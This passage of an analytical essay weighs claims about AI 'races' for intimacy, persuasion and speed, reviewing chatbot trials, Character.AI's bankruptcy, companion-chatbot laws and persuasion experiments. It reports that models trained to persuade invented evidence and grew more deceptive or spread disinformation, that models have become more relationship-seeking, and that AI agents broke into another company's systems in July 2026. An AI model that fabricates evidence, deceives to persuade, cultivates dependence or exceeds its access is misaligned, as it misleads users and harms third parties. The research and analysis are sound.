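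Longer trials have mostly found small effects or none. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant difference in social health between the groups. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They varied whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal. Neither significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but lonely people may use it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial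 can't show how they would have fared without one.

The most informative trial varied the chatbot's warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models to make five versions, from cold and formal to effusively friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the chatbot more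 while liking it less. Using a warm version instead of a cold one led to this pattern in about one more person out of every 23.

Kirk and colleagues also found that both appeal and attachment peaked when warmth was at half strength, and that the friendliest version put people off. A race for intimacy would therefore have a stopping point, at least for the average user, which the image of a race to the bottom leaves out. The researchers placed the typical 2025 model a little below that point. They also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Competition could explain this trend, but so could training on users' ratings, which a company might do even without rivals.

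Four weeks may be too short for the harms Stein fears to appear. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who had stayed more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The links were weak, and the second survey measured time with others and well-being at the same time, so the unhappiness may have come first and led people to withdraw from others and turn to chatbots.

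### Does intimacy pay?

The Center for Humane Technology's *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026) calls therapy and companionship "the #1 use case for AI". The claim goes back to a 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Marc Zao-Sanders, who ranked uses from posts on Reddit and other forums. That method measures what people find worth discussing. In records of actual conversations, these uses make up a small share. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified 1.9 percent of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent as games and role play. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9 percent of conversations were emotional, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 percent. Pattie Maes of MIT, a guest of the center, said in *Echo Chambers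 of One* that only a very small share of ChatGPT users treated it like a lover or closest friend.

The center is wrong about the leading use of AI, but it is right that people widely use AI for emotional support and companionship. Even a small share of messages can involve many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people. In a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33 percent of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most of the 33 percent had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app.

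Most of the industry's revenue gives companies little reason to seek intimacy. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and a firm that buys Claude to write software gains nothing if its programmers grow fond of it. Consumers usually pay a flat fee, while every reply uses computing power the company must pay for, so a subscriber who talks all evening is less profitable than one who asks two questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it so heavily. An hour of scrolling costs a social media company far less. But an attached subscriber is less likely to cancel, as with Netflix, and a companion conversation uses less computing power than a day of programming.

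Advertising changes companies' incentives. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on its free and cheapest plans. It promised not to optimise for time spent, but each additional conversation is now another chance to show an advertisement. Meta has gone further. Since December 2025, it has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. This makes a user who confides in the assistant valuable even if the conversation is short, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmer models made people slightly more comfortable about sharing personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's company, sells closeness more openly. In July 2025, it gave subscribers to its chatbot Grok an animated companion named Ani, who grows more affectionate as the user flirts with her.

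### The failure of Character.AI

Character.AI came closer than most companies to winning the race that Raskin described. It had 28 million active users, according to De Freitas, and its chief executive said in 2025 that they spent an average of more than an hour a day on the app. Intimacy held people's attention, but the company made very little money from it. The chief executive expected annual revenue to reach about $50 million by the end of that year, or roughly $2 per user.

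It also brought lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. Other families also sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. On October 12, 2026, it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism (October 2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A buyer then won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company promised that the service would continue. The buyer will receive adults' data but not under-18s' accounts or data.

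This is strong evidence that holding an intimate place in people's lives isn't enough to win a market. It is weaker evidence that seeking one hurts a business, because the lawsuits and the loss of teenage users may have done much of the damage, and Google had hired away the founders in 2024. A company that already sells advertising or has other products to support a companion could survive on revenue too low to sustain Character.AI.

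### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first American laws on companion chatbots. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue.

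*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that legislators in nearly every other state have also introduced bills, most of which focus on disclosure. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users mistake a chatbot for a person, and that knowing the truth doesn't stop them from responding emotionally. An early draft of SB 243 would have done more about the incentive by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use a chatbot more. This requirement would have bound every competitor in California at once, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

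## Competition in persuasion and in speed of release

In "The AI Dilemma", Raskin argued that AI could learn to influence people by practising. He compared this to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that improved by playing against itself and went on to beat the world's best Go players. In his imagined version, "AlphaPersuade", two language models each receive a secret topic, and each tries to get the other to say positive things about it. The more successful model wins, and training makes the moves it used more likely. To win, a model has to predict its opponent's goal and what would change its answers. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Raskin called this "completely possible with today's technology" and said the result would be better at persuasion than any known human. He expected companies to use it in the race to intimacy.

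The comparison with Go assumes that persuasion has a clear score. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can play millions of games without asking anyone. AlphaPersuade's score is based on what the other model says, so a player could win by asking its opponent to repeat a flattering sentence, which wouldn't change a person's mind. A score based on belief would be better, but people have to report their beliefs, which is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the listener, which requires the bigger assumption that skill at persuading a model carries over to people.

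### Practising on models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small model to change another model's opinions, and found that it also got better at persuading models it hadn't practised on. Extending this result to people is harder. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found that people and models respond to the same strongest cues, but that new content and assertive language sway people more, while formatting sways models more. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scores simulated listeners on how closely their belief changes during a conversation match a person's. Ordinary language models scored 64, compared with 80 for a human reference.

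The closest anyone has come to building AlphaPersuade is a simulated courtroom. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models prosecute historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds, and the prosecutor was rewarded for raising it. Against a juror that started at 10 percent, one model raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. It also invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after.

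Training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, so not all of this was lying. When Wei and colleagues penalised fabrication, threats and similar tactics, the same model used 57 percent fewer of them, but its persuasiveness then improved by only 27 percent. The juror was always a model, so the experiment can't show whether a human jury would have believed the inventions.

### What persuades people

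Training on people's reactions avoids that problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

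This raised the persuasive effect of freely available models by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points. Practice on people's reactions helps, but far less than practice helped AlphaGo.

The most persuasive instruction, to offer facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to a person's views and background added less than half a point. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the shift reached 15.9 points, and the chatbot made 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across the experiments.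 But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted views by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average. In another study, AI raised an extra 21 pence per person for Save the Children from a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised an extra 7 pence.

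Raskin was right that AI would overtake human experts, at least in text conversations between strangers. But his explanation looks wrong, because the AI's advantage came from the number of claims it could make, not from any special insight into the listener. The AI wrote messages of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

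Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

These results suggest how competition could make persuasion less honest. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A campaign gains nothing by lying if it can find as many true things to say, but one that doesn't pay anyone to check its claims saves money and persuades just as well as a rival that does.

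### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried to observe this kind of pressure directly. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on its winning messages.

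They report in their summary that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from simulated customers, who made no purchases. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches.

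The effect was larger in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, although one of El and Zou's examples is a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the article said at least 78. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. El and Zou checked only one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. They didn't test whether real voters or social media users would respond the same way.

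*Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a similar drift among competing AI agents rewarded only for winning, and reports that deceptive tactics carried over to new situations more easily than honest ones. Together, the simulations make it plausible that rewarding a model for winning an audience makes it somewhat less honest. They don't show that a company has to accept this loss of honesty. In El and Zou's set-up, both messages in each training pair came from the same model, so there was no honest firm to lose customers to a dishonest one.

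### The "last human election"

Raskin also forecast in the talk that "2024 will be the last human election". He meant that people would still stand for office, but the side with more computing power would win. AI would write messages, test them on the whole population, and run bots that spent years building relationships with voters to persuade them.

Strictly, this is a claim about elections after 2024, so evidence from that year can only show whether the change had begun, and it mostly hadn't. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half weren't meant to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a synthetic copy of it to talk to voters. Each of the deceptive uses would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars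 to produce without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count from the American election in which fakes made without AI were seven times as common as those made with it.

In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that his institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. There was little of it, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it. He did find that realistic fakes left some voters unsure whether genuine material was real. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) agree that the predicted catastrophe didn't happen, but warn that the data are too poor for firm conclusions.

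These researchers mostly counted fake images, audio and video, while Raskin was more worried about conversation. The evidence on conversation is less reassuring. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. But the experimenters had assigned those people to talk to it. Outside an experiment, a campaign would have to find voters willing to discuss politics with a machine, and repeat the conversation before the effect wore off.

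A companion chatbot wouldn't have this difficulty, because its users come back of their own accord. These return visits are the most plausible link between the race to intimacy and political power. The experiments can't measure the strength of that link, because their participants were talking to strangers.

### Are critics repeating the sales pitch?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that accepts and repeats exaggerated claims about a technology's power. *The Social Dilemma* was one of his targets. The writer Cory Doctorow had made a similar argument in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He argued that technology companies tell advertisers they can change what people think and want, and that the companies' critics believe them. Doctorow thinks the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly. In his view,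 what looks like mind control is mostly finding people who were already interested or lying to them, and tricks that do get around people's judgment soon wear off.

"The AI Dilemma" gives this charge some support. Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which only 162 people answered that question.

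Several findings also support Vinsel and Doctorow. Harris's "voodoo doll" and Raskin's AlphaPersuade both suggest that influencing a person depends on having a detailed model of them, yet personalisation added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. The effects of a conversation shrank over the following months, and the appeal of warm chatbots over four weeks, much as Doctorow would expect. The 2024 elections went ahead without the predicted disruption.

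But the experiments with debaters and fundraisers are difficult to dismiss as hype. University and government researchers ran them with control groups, and one experiment measured the outcome in real money. Doctorow may be right that no mind control is involved, since the AI mostly won by making more claims than a person could, but that doesn't make the influence small. A chatbot that makes 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour, some of them false, can mislead people simply because they are willing to consider evidence.

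### The race to recklessness

Harris calls it a "race to recklessness" when AI companies release powerful systems faster than they can make them safe. In the 2023 talk, he and Raskin presented this as the same process as the race for attention. They said that any technology that confers power starts a race, which ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate. Harris pointed out that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months.

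The resemblance is real, but the differences affect who has a reason to object.

| | Attention | Intimacy | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What firms compete for | Users' time | A close relationship with the user | The most capable model, released first |
| Who is harmed | Mainly users | Users and people close to them | Potentially anyone |
| Whether customers notice | Often, as regret | Sometimes, after they are attached | Rarely, before an accident |
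| Who could stop it | Phone makers or governments | Governments and courts | Governments, or the leading companies together |

In Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms, users leave a platform that treats them badly enough, which limits how bad it can become. Nothing similar protects people who never used the product. In July 2026, AI agents created by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. A customer who stayed with OpenAI because its models were better would have had no reason to leave beforehand, and the other company couldn't have prevented the break-in by cancelling a subscription.

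### Can AI companies slow down together?

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls such warnings a "misdirection play". He argues that executives describe the danger as something others must prevent, which draws attention away from what they could do themselves. Barrett writes that Amodei should slow down his own company if he believes AI is improving too fast.

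Harris thinks fear could change the companies' behaviour. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said that the race will change once competitors fear a loss shared by everyone more than losing to a rival.

An invented example shows the race as Harris usually describes it. Two companies each choose to go fast or slow. If both go slow, each gains 3, and if both go fast, each gains 1. If only one goes fast, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both went slow.

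Now suppose that if either company goes fast, the risk of a disaster lowers each company's average payoff by 2. A company with a slow rival then gets 2 if it goes fast and 3 if it stays slow, so two slow companies will stay slow. But a company with a fast rival gets −1 if it goes fast and −2 if it goes slow, so it still goes fast. Harris is right that shared fear changes the race, but fear alone doesn't end it, because each company also needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back.

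Barrett's advice makes more sense if each fast company adds a separate risk that lowers everyone's payoff by 2. A company with a fast rival then gets −3 by going fast and −2 by going slow, so it should slow down even if its rival doesn't. Many of the dangers he lists are separate risks of this kind, including a company's experimental models breaking into other people's servers, or criminals using its products to design weapons. A company can test and secure its own models better without its rivals' permission, so the premise that no firm can stop on its own is too strong for that kind of safety work. The premise is more convincing for the overall pace of AI development, because if one company pauses, the others can continue.

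Rules that bind every company could provide the assurance a voluntary pause lacks. Barrett wants companies to tighten their own standards without waiting for a global agreement, while lawmakers turn the effective measures into law and add to them as AI develops.

Customers have less reason to welcome a slowdown in AI releases than restraint in the race for attention. An agreement to remove streaks or autoplay would mostly benefit app users, but delaying better AI models could leave paying customers with a worse product, even if it made everyone else safer.

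An agreement between American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese ones. President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must beat China. Barrett says this argument makes no sense on close inspection, but the companies can't settle that question among themselves.
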